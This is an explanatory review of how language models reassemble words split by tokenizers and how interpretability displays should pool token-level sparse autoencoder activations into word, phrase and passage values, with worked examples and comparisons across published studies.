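When "shown" is split into "show" and "n", the model seems to be writing "nights" after the "n". A highlight on that "n" could therefore come from a feature for words that start with n, unrelated to "shown".

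Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones to find out which components determine whether a split succeeds. In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last piece. For example, "po + or" succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err + or" fails with 0.48. The difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry that information to the last position. In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first piece, as in "fo + lder" (0.94) and "fo + od" (0.51). In these pairs, attention delivers nearly the same information in both runs, so the difference must arise when the MLP combines it with the last piece.

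They then used activation patching, which means copying one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and letting the model finish. If the copied component matters, the failed run should move towards the successful word. They report how much of the distance it covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

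Each $c$ measures similarity to the successful word. When the words shared a last piece, copying the layer 1 attention output raised the average $c$ from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful runs averaged 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. When the words shared a first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

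Attention moves information between all sorts of tokens, so the effect might not be specific to words. Busigin and Pinter tested this by trying the attention patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to reconstruct. It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also raised the model's agreement with the unsplit word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, though successful splits reached 60.4%.

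Three heads make most of attention's contribution at layer 1, but their output points only slightly towards the vector for the whole word. The layer 1 MLP combines this weak signal with the last piece to produce something close to the word's full representation. Removing the MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the MLP does this. Kaplan and colleagues compare it to looking the word up in a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up from zero, saw canonicity rise smoothly, and concluded that the MLP doesn't use a lookup. Their test doesn't seem to rule one out, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and scaling up a retrieved vector might raise canonicity just as smoothly. But both groups find the MLP's contribution essential.

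### How many layers it takes

Llama2-7B completes most of its processing of a two-piece word by layer 2. It takes until layer 5 for three-piece words, but only until layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help by passing information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at all the middle pieces with states from a failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

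They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The depth depended mainly on how a model represents the order of its tokens. Some models, including Llama and Gemma, use a method called RoPE, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses a related method, ALiBi. Others, including GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each absolute position and have to work out distances from those. The last three columns below give the first layer at which copying the entire state at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap:

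| Model | Position method | Layers in model | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Size, training data and tokenizer did not explain the division. Busigin and Pinter suggest that direct access to distance lets attention find the previous piece in one step, but they haven't tested this explanation.

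The early layers already show whether reconstruction is likely to succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early-layer states in each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The further a new state lies along that direction, the more likely the split is to succeed. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across all twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of splits made the task easier, so a tool that had to classify every word would probably do worse.

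The main limitation is the choice of words. All of them are English, and all exist as single tokens, because the comparison requires a run with the word unsplit. This excludes rare words, technical terms and most unusual names, which are the words that tokenizers actually split. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues on naturally split words suggest that something similar happens there, but do not show which components are responsible. Canonicity also treats the model's own state for the unsplit word as correct, so a split word that reached a different state that works just as well would still count as a partial failure.

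### Recovering words from single characters

A harsher test is to give a subword model its text one character at a time. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that chat-style models kept up to 90.8% of their usual performance when text was split into single characters, and up to 93.4% when it was split randomly.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, investigated whether such models work with the characters directly or rebuild the usual tokens first. They ran three models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they compared the state at every character with the model's input vocabulary and kept the five closest tokens. The recovery score is the share of the usual tokens that turn up anywhere among these matches:

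$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of distinct tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced, and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all matches at layer $\ell$. If a question normally contains ten distinct tokens and seven of them turn up, the score is 70%. The table gives each model's best layer, as a range over the four question sets:

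| Model | Highest recovery score | Change in accuracy with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7 to 96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1 to 55.4% | −2.3 to −9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9 to 71.2% | −30.8 to −35.8 points |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so token recovery alone does not predict how much accuracy a model loses. Part of the reason may be that Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens in their early layers and also lost less accuracy.

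The score could be too generous, because it counts a token even if the match occurs at an unrelated character. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement using only the token's own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Long tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, whose score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for those with five or more.

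They also tested whether the models use the recovered words. At the characters of each token, they subtracted the part of the state that points in that token's direction. Doing this from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while starting in later layers made little difference. Even in Llama, which recovers a quarter of the tokens early, removing those tokens badly hurt performance.

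A second test blocked attention among the characters of each token. Doing this in early layers lowered both recovery and accuracy. Given "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, a model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", that fell to 0.18, close to "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still predicted capitals but could no longer identify the country.

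It is uncertain how far this extends beyond English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of unusual splits varies widely between languages, models and tasks. The word-recovery experiments did not cover multilingual tokenizers or byte-level input.

### Reading the last piece, layer by layer

A highlight on "arian" can mean different things at different layers of the same model. At layer 0 of Llama2-7B, the earlier piece of the word has no measurable effect on reconstruction yet, so a feature that fires on "arian" at that layer most likely responds to "arian" itself and should also fire on it in other words.

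Features from the earliest layers follow the vocabulary closely. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers 3.9 million features in six models and finds that features for one particular token are concentrated in layer 0 of GPT-2 small and layers 0 to 4 of Gemma. It counts only tokens that begin a word, so it does not show how many features respond to fragments such as "arian". *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports a sharp change in the early layers of GPT-2 small. Busigin and Pinter did not test that model, but in GPT-2 Large a two-piece word takes about a fifth of the layers, which would be around layer 2 of GPT-2 small's twelve.

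Once the model has combined a word's pieces, colour on the last piece may reflect the whole word, and the model may have used the first piece even if it is white. Each feature still needs checking, because the model never combines the pieces of some words, and some last pieces act as the start of another word. Ordinary text often provides a check, because the same word can be whole in one place and split in another. In Pythia's tokenizer, "Harvard" is one token after a space, but "Har" and "vard" without one. A feature that fires on the whole token and on "vard" in "Harvard", but not on "vard" in other names, probably stands for the university. Researchers can also deliberately split words differently to test a display.

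Kaplan and colleagues found that the match between a word and the model's state at its last piece weakened after the middle of the model, possibly because the state was shifting towards predicting the next token. So a late-layer feature that activates on the "arian" in "libertarian" might represent libertarians, or it might raise the probability that "Party" comes next.

Model families also differ in how a word's pieces relate to the whole word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding the states of two pieces gives a vector that aligns well with the whole word in Gemma and Aya, while Llama, Falcon and Qwen2.5 show other patterns across their layers. A display should therefore take a word's value from its first piece, its last piece or all of them together depending on the model, the layer and the feature.

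## Turning token activations into word and phrase values

To give a word one colour, a tool has to reduce the activations of the word's tokens to one number. The formula is an aggregation rule, and machine-learning papers usually call the step pooling. For a single-token word, every common rule returns the token's own activation, so the choice of rule affects only words that the tokenizer splits.

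The share of such words varies widely between languages. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, counted them in samples from nine languages. The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, split 14% of the English words, 67% of the Finnish and 76% of the Korean. The rule for combining token values can therefore affect the colours of most words in a Korean text, but far fewer in an English one.

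### Six rules

A word of $k$ tokens has activations $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and token $j$ covers $n_j$ of the word's characters.

| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_j a_j$ | How strongly does the feature fire anywhere in the word? |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j a_j$ | How active is it on an average piece? |
| Sum | $\sum_j a_j$ | How much activation falls on the word in total? |
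| First piece | $a_1$ | How active is it when the model has read only the start? |
| Last piece | $a_k$ | How active is it once the model has read the whole word? |
| Character-weighted mean | $\sum_j n_j a_j \,/\, \sum_j n_j$ | How strong is the colour on an average letter? |

Taking the maximum over a word's pieces keeps the peak activation, but one unrelated piece can colour the whole word. If the "n" of "show + n" activates a feature for words that start with n, the maximum colours all of "shown". Words with more pieces are more likely to have this problem.

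Taking the mean activation over a word's tokens penalises words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose a feature for Harvard University reaches 8 when "Harvard" is a single token. When the name is split into "Har" and "vard", the feature is 0 on the first token and 8 on the second. The mean falls from 8 to 4, although the peak activation is the same in both cases.

The sum has the opposite bias. If a feature for Finnish text has an activation of 2 on every token, a five-token Finnish word scores 10 and a one-token word scores 2. The advantage of the sum is that the word values add up to the total for the text, provided that no token belongs to two words.

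The first piece may be too short to identify the word: the "t" of "tiktoken" could begin thousands of other words. The rule mainly suits features that respond to how words begin.

Using the last piece's activation as the word's value can miss features that fire earlier, for example on a name the model recognises halfway through. The value also depends on where the tool marks the end of the word. If the tool treats "Israel's" as one word, the last piece is the possessive ending, and the word's value may have little to do with Israel.

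The character-weighted mean matches what the reader sees. If each letter takes the colour of its token, this rule gives the average colour of the letters. But the model doesn't use the number of letters in a token when it computes an activation, so a long inactive token can lower a word's value just because it has many letters.

These rules also apply when the tokenizer splits a single character. For the Arabic letter ث, the first-piece and last-piece rules each miss one of the two features described earlier, while the maximum keeps both. Weighting by characters doesn't help because both tokens cover the same letter, but a tool could weight by bytes instead.

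### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A feature has activations of 0, 1 and 8 on the three pieces of a word, and the pieces have 2, 3 and 5 letters. A second word is a single token with an activation of 4. The character-weighted mean of the first word is

$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 + 5 \times 8}{2 + 3 + 5} = \frac{43}{10} = 4.3$$

The last two columns show which words a display would colour if it left everything below a threshold white:

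| Rule | Split word | One-token word | Ranked higher | Coloured at threshold 3.5 | Coloured at threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 4 | split | both | split only |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | one-token | one-token only | neither |
| Sum | 9 | 4 | split | both | split only |
| First piece | 0 | 4 | one-token | one-token only | neither |
| Last piece | 8 | 4 | split | both | split only |
| Character-weighted mean | 4.3 | 4 | split | both | neither |

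Unlike the other four rules, the mean and first-piece rules rank the one-token word higher. The character-weighted mean ranks it lower by only a small margin. If the pieces had 5, 3 and 2 letters instead, the character-weighted mean would be 1.9 for the same activations, and the one-token word would rank higher.

When displays colour only the words above a threshold, two displays of the same data can colour entirely different words. A threshold of 3.5 on the mean activation colours only the one-token word, while a threshold of 5 on the maximum colours only the split word. A reader who sees only one of these displays cannot tell that the other is possible.

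The word's colour also depends on whether the tool applies the threshold before or after combining the pieces. If it first sets every token below 3.5 to zero, the split word's activations become 0, 0 and 8, and their mean of 2.7 gives the word a faint colour. If the tool averages first, the mean is 3, which is below the threshold, so the word stays white.

The colour scale must also suit the rule. Many tools set the strongest colour at the feature's highest activation on any token. Five of the rules keep every word within that limit, but the sum can exceed it, as the 9 in the table shows. The display must then cap the colour or extend the scale.

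### The first piece or the last

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (September 2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder reveal a word's part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner. They ran 14,353 English sentences with hand-checked labels through LLaMA-3-8B and encoded the states at layer 30 with an autoencoder of 131,072 features. They matched tokens to words by overlapping positions and, where a word had several tokens, kept only the activations of the first token.

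The features carried information about part of speech. A classifier using them labeled 88% of words correctly, compared with 54% when the researchers replaced the parts of speech with a random label for each word form. A classifier using 498 selected features was about as accurate as one using the full set. Classifiers used 10,043 features for nouns and 8,877 for adjectives, but only 2,647 for determiners and 645 for coordinating conjunctions.

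Bondielli and colleagues give two reasons for using a word's leftmost piece. The first is that the model can identify the word as early as that piece, which is true only if the piece is distinctive, unlike "S" in "Sylvain" or "t" in "tiktoken". The second is that averaging across pieces could dilute the activations that encode part of speech. This is a sound objection to averaging, but using the last piece would avoid dilution equally well.

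They used the leftmost piece throughout and did not compare it with other aggregation rules, though they repeated parts of the analysis at layers 2 and 15 and varied two settings of the classification procedure. Another rule would probably change the overall accuracy little, because the tokenizer leaves most English words whole. The comparison between kinds of words is more sensitive to the rule. Determiners and conjunctions are short and common, so they are nearly always single tokens and the rule rarely matters for them. Nouns, adjectives and names are split more often. Some of the extra features for nouns may therefore come from the variety of first fragments rather than from a property of nouns. Repeating the analysis with the last piece, on split words only, would test this.

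Most of the evidence favours using the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues, and Busigin and Pinter all found that GPT-style models tend to assemble a word at its last piece. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of grammatical information in language models, cites the first two papers as its reason for using the last piece.

Ács and colleagues did compare the rules. They trained small classifiers on the states of mBERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, to recognise grammatical properties of words, using nine ways of combining the pieces. These are some of the results for mBERT, in percent correct:

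| Task | First piece | Last piece | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish nouns: case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| Czech adjectives: gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| English verbs: form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| Arabic nouns: case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Korean: part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| English: part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

Using the first piece worked badly even though both models are bidirectional, so its state could already include information from the later pieces. In a left-to-right model, the first piece's state can't include that information. One of the nine methods learned how much weight to give each piece, and it gave the last piece the most weight for more than 80% of words.

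Part of this advantage comes from grammar. Finnish and Czech mark case and gender at the end of the word, so the last piece often contains the ending. Ács and colleagues had no data for a language that relies heavily on prefixes, and they name Swahili and Indonesian as languages still to test. The first piece worked as well as the last, or slightly better, for recognising names of people, places and organisations.

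The first-piece rule can also fail for purely technical reasons. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer marks the start of each word with a special symbol, which became a token by itself in 87% of the Chinese words and 93% of the Japanese ones. A tool that took the first piece would then read the activation of a token that contains no text.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found the last piece more accurate than the mean for grammatical properties in the multilingual model mT5. But *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that in a Finnish–English translation model with subword tokens, the maximum did best on four of six tests, and the first and last pieces usually did worse than both the maximum and the mean.

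All of these comparisons used the model's whole state, which holds many properties at once. The best rule for that state may not suit a single feature, which can fire on any piece of a word. For a left-to-right model, the last piece is the best-supported default for studying a word's meaning. Comparing its activation with the maximum across the word's pieces shows whether the feature fires more strongly on an earlier piece.

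### Merging pieces in practice

Researchers who explain text classifiers had to deal with split words before sparse autoencoders existed for language models. Their displays show attributions, which estimate how much each token contributed to the classifier's decision. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents". When Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) prepared such displays for a user survey in *More Than Words*, they merged the pieces of each split word and gave the word the mean of the pieces' attributions.

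For whole sentences, however, they summed the attributions. Both methods they used produce attributions that add up to the classifier's score, so a sentence's sum is its share of that score. Averaging within words loses this property. If a word's three pieces contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the word contributes 0.6, but the display would show 0.2. Feature activations at different tokens don't add up to any such score, so this reason for summing doesn't apply to them.

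Participants in the survey judged whether film reviews were positive and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. Some saw plain text, and others saw the text with the most important 10% highlighted, either as words or as sentences.

| Text | No highlights | Words highlighted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% correct | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% | 61% | 65% |

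Zafar and colleagues conclude that highlighted sentences help people more than highlighted words. But the direct comparisons aren't statistically significant on either set of texts after correction for multiple tests, and on film reviews people did best with no highlights. Some highlights also stopped mid-sentence because the display cut off sentences that exceeded the 10% limit.

Later tools let users choose the units themselves. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes how users of Captum, an open-source library from Meta, can define a unit as a token, word, phrase or sentence, and group units that belong together. The paper's example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer." Replacing only "Palm" would probably produce a city that doesn't exist, and the model might react to the strange name. Captum can instead replace all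 of "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and measure how the model's output changes. It can also treat "spending" as one unit when a tokenizer splits it into "sp" and "ending".

Replacing a whole unit at once gives one measurement per unit, so there are no token scores to combine. Zafar and colleagues compared this with adding up token scores, using SHAP, a method that replaces many random combinations of units and therefore gives slightly different results each time. When they replaced whole sentences, repeated runs agreed on the most important quarter of sentences more than token-level runs agreed on the most important quarter of tokens. The median advantage was 12 to 67 percentage points, depending on the trained classifier and the texts. When they instead scored tokens and added up the scores by sentence, agreement ranged from 17 points worse to 13 points better than in the token-level runs.

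The model computes feature activations at every token, whatever unit the user chooses. The user's choice of unit determines which tokens' activations to combine, but not how to combine them. A tool can still measure a whole word's influence on a feature by replacing the word and recording how much the feature's activation falls at a later token.

### Phrases and the gaps in them

A feature often fires on only some of the words in a phrase. Suppose a feature for central banks has activations of 6 on "Bank", 0 on "of" and 7 on "England". A display that colours only words with nonzero activations would highlight "Bank" and "England" but not the "of" between them. Zafar and colleagues argue that such scattered highlights take more effort to read.

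A tool can fill such gaps by joining two active words when no more than a set number of inactive words lie between them. With a limit of one, "Bank of England" becomes a single highlight. But the same rule also joins the two cities in "Paris and Lyon", and it would turn a long list of cities into one highlight. Raising the limit makes the highlights smoother but less accurate.

The limit on gap length should be set in words, not tokens. Otherwise, the tool may fill a gap in English but leave the equivalent gap open in Finnish. Filled words need a different mark from active ones, such as an underline, because colouring "of" would show an activation that the model never computed. Filled words should also be left out of any statistics about the feature.

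When the boundaries of a phrase are known in advance, for example from a program that finds names, the tool can mark the whole phrase without guessing at gaps and combine the activations inside it. It can do so in two steps, first giving each word a value and then combining those values, so that each word counts once however many pieces it has. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 rules for reducing a text to a single vector, including one of this kind that averages only the last piece of each word. For a phrase made up of the two words in the worked example, the mean over all four tokens would be 3.25, while the mean over the last pieces of the two words would be 6.

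### How length distorts the value of a passage

Longer passages give a feature more opportunities to fire, which affects most of the rules. Suppose a feature fires by accident on 1% of tokens, independently of each other. The chance that it fires at least once among $n$ tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, the chance of at least one active token is about 10% for a phrase of 10 tokens, 63% for a paragraph of 100 and 99% for a passage of 500. A tool that marks every passage with at least one active token would therefore mark nearly all long passages and few short ones. The maximum is also biased toward long passages, though less strongly, and the sum grows with length. The mean removes this growth but gives low values to features that fire only once in a long passage. A single activation of 8 gives a mean of 0.8 over 10 tokens and 0.016 over 500.

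Which of these faults matters most depends on the task. *Latent Terms* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features for document search and found that the sum worked slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because a document that mentions a topic many times is more relevant than one that mentions it once. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025), a few features dominated the average over a sentence, while a feature for numbers had little influence on it.

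Using the last token's value requires no aggregation across tokens, and in a left-to-right model the last token is the only position with access to the whole passage. *Follow the Features* (2026), which selected training examples for a chat model by their features, reports a small advantage for the last token over the mean, with the resulting models scoring 4.18 and 3.68 respectively on a combined measure. For whole sentences, however, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker signal from the last token than from an average over several tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. The last token is also often a full stop, which has its own peculiarities.

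Averaging activations corrects for the length of a text but not for differences in what long texts contain. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) compared mean feature activations between the answers that people had chosen and rejected in a set of safety judgements collected by Anthropic. Features for quotations and formal language still stood out in the rejected answers, because those answers often complied with a harmful request at length and quoted sources, whereas the preferred answer was often a single irrelevant sentence. Ruling out such effects requires passages of similar length as well as a suitable formula.

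### Dictionaries for longer stretches of text

The rules so far combine activations from an autoencoder that encodes one token at a time. Another approach is to train the autoencoder itself on longer stretches. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, introduced autoencoders that encode a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens at once. They average the model's states over the chunk first and then compute the features from that average:

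$$\text{token level: } \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} f_i(x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{chunk level: } f_i\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the chunk. The two formulas can give very different results because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose the encoder's sums for three tokens are −12, 1 and 8 before that step. At the token level, the activations are 0, 1 and 8, with a mean of 3. At the chunk level, the encoder works with the average of the three sums, which is −1, so the activation is 0. The token-level formula discards the evidence against the feature in the −12, which the chunk-level formula keeps. The encoders in this study use a stricter cutoff than zero, but the order of averaging and applying the cutoff matters for the same reason.

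Wang and colleagues trained three versions. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average state of its own chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average state of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model processed separately. Neighbouring passages usually share a topic but not exact wording, so this should favour features that represent topics. Joint-Chunk does both. They compared these with two token-level autoencoders. All five used the same model (Qwen3.5-9B), the same one billion tokens of text and the same dictionary size (65,536 features).

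To see how many features represented more than specific wording, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a language model inspect ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for the standard token-level autoencoder.

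The methods differed most clearly in a test on backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. Token-level features often respond to the word "wait", which can signal backtracking but also occurs in "Please wait by the entrance". When the researchers removed words like this but kept the change of plan, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the features of both token-level autoencoders detected fewer than 5%.

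Cross-Chunk did best at finding another passage from the same document among 749 candidates. The candidates all had the same length, and the correct one shared few words with the query, so length and vocabulary were little help in identifying it. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better of the token-level autoencoders.

These tests evaluate passages, which suits features trained on passages. A token-level feature that correctly identifies a punctuation mark fails the test for meaning by design. Chunk-level features are less useful for highlighting because each has only one activation for at least 32 tokens in training, so they can colour a paragraph but cannot show which word in it mattered.

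Temporal sparse autoencoders, the better token-level method in that search test, keep one activation per token and try to make some features steadier. Bhalla and colleagues reasoned that the subject of a text changes slowly, while grammar changes from word to word. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level features and added a training penalty for each pair of neighbouring tokens:

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t, z_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_t, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

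Here $z_t$ is the list of high-level activations at token $t$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over the preceding tokens of all the pairs in a training batch, most of which come from other texts. The penalty is small when a token's activations are more similar to those of its own preceding token than to those of the others in the batch. Without this comparison, the autoencoder could satisfy the requirement by making the features constant everywhere. The full penalty also makes the comparison in the other direction. The remaining 80% of the features don't have this requirement and account for what the high-level features leave unexplained.

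To measure steadiness, Bhalla and colleagues took each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the model's state, and averaged over features. Lower values mean smoother features. The comparison is with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same division into two groups but no penalty on neighbours:

| Model and autoencoder | All features | High-level 20% | Other 80% |
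|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160m, temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160m, Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The method makes the dictionary as a whole only slightly smoother. It mostly sorts the features, putting those with steady activations in the first group and those with fluctuating activations in the second. Both autoencoders reconstruct the model's states about equally well.

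Replacing the comparison with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours made the high-level features less smooth and less informative about the subject of the text. Pairing each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour made the features more informative about which text a token came from and less informative about its part of speech.

Smoother features produce longer, more continuous highlights, which can extend into unrelated text. Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin, and plotted the most active features. Most switched on and off where the texts changed, but some kept firing in later texts unrelated to them. The researchers suggest that the model may still hold information from the earlier text. A reader who saw only the later text would not understand why it was highlighted.

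### Choosing a rule by purpose

A browsing tool should colour each token by its own activation, outline the words, and use the maximum token activation wherever the display needs one value per word. The maximum keeps the strongest examples at the top of a list, and the colours show which token produced it. Where colouring tokens separately would be confusing, as with characters split across tokens, the tool can show the separate values when the reader points at the word.

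Counting how often a feature fires requires an activation threshold for tokens, fixed in advance. A word counts once if any of its tokens exceeds the threshold. Counting tokens would let a four-token word count up to four times. Words with more tokens have more chances to exceed the threshold, so the report should give separate rates for whole and split words alongside the count. Counts for different passages are comparable only if the passages are the same length.

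A poor rule distorts comparisons between languages most, because the share of split words differs so much between them. The mean would make a feature look weaker in Finnish than in English even if it responded equally strongly to the last piece of every word, and the sum could make it look stronger. For a left-to-right model, the last piece is the safest choice, ideally with results broken down by the number of pieces. If the maximum leads to a different conclusion, the difference between the languages may come from their tokenization. For languages written without spaces, the result also depends on how the text is divided into words.

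For names of people and places, a separate program or hand-made labels can supply the boundaries of the full name, and the activation at its last token gives the name's value. This treats "Space Needle" as one item and uses the activation at the point where the model has processed the whole name. The maximum activation across the name's tokens is a useful second value, since the model may recognise a long name before it ends. The boundaries must exclude the possessive ending, or the value for "Israel's" will come from the "s".

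## Highlights on spaces, line breaks and punctuation

Combining a word's tokens into one value works only when there is a word to colour. Many tokens consist only of spaces or a line break, and a few correspond to no text at all. A feature can be strongly active on any of these, and what the reader sees depends on how the display handles tokens with no visible text.

### Tokens with nothing to see

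By default, web browsers show any run of spaces and line breaks as a single space, so a feature display can alter whitespace by accident. Some tools strip whitespace from each token's text, while others replace it with symbols, such as ␣ for a space and ↵ for a line break.

| Token | Whitespace stripped | Whitespace kept but invisible | Whitespace drawn as symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| `␣great` | colour on the word only | colour begins in the gap before the word | colour on ␣ and the word |
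| `␣␣␣` (indentation) | nothing, activation lost | a coloured blank, often shrunk to one space | colour on three symbols |
| `↵` | nothing, lines run together | a new line without colour, or a coloured gap | colour on ↵ |
| `,↵` | colour on the comma | colour on the comma | colour on the comma and ↵ |
| start marker | nothing | nothing | a labelled box, if the tool adds one |

The space at the start of a word token causes the least trouble. When two neighbouring words are both active, the highlight also covers the space between them, so they look like one phrase. When only the second is active, its highlight begins right where the first word ends. Stripping the space makes the highlight neater but hides the difference between `␣great` and `great`, which are separate tokens and can activate different features.

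Indentation matters more, because in languages such as Python the number of spaces determines what the code does. GPT-2's initial splitting pattern attaches the last space of a run to the following word, so four spaces before `return` become three spaces and then `␣return`. If a feature for nested loops fires on the three spaces, a display that strips them shows no colour where the feature is active. But if the display keeps them, a single token of fifteen spaces produces a wide coloured bar, although it has only one activation, like any other token.

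Tokenizers also differ in what they attach to a line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, note that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 tokenizers merge a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma-3's keeps them separate. The same activity at the end of a line of verse would therefore highlight the comma in Qwen3, and a reader would take it for a response to commas. In Gemma-3 it might highlight nothing visible. A count of activations on line breaks has to include every token that contains one.

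Many tokenizers insert a start marker before the text. If a feature activates most strongly on that marker, a display that shows only the text can put an excerpt at the top of its list of strongest examples but show no colour in it. If the marker's value also sets the colour scale, any highlights in the text look pale.

### Rhymes planned at a line break

A line break is the first position with access to the whole line before it and the last position before the next line begins, so the model's state there can hold information about either line. Some features active at a line break respond to the break itself or track the length of the line, but others represent something else.

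The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the choice of "rabbit" using an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another on a single prompt. The features come from a substitute model that replaces the neurons in Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features.

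In the graph, features at "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also help produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from a different poem, at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, possibly because the model does not always plan or because the substitute model lacks the relevant features.

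The "green" feature also fires on the word "green" in ordinary text, even when misspelled. A reader would probably label it "the word green" based on its strongest examples. That label is reasonable, but it would make a highlighted line break in a poem look like a mistake. If the display hid line breaks, the reader would not see that the feature was active before the word appeared.

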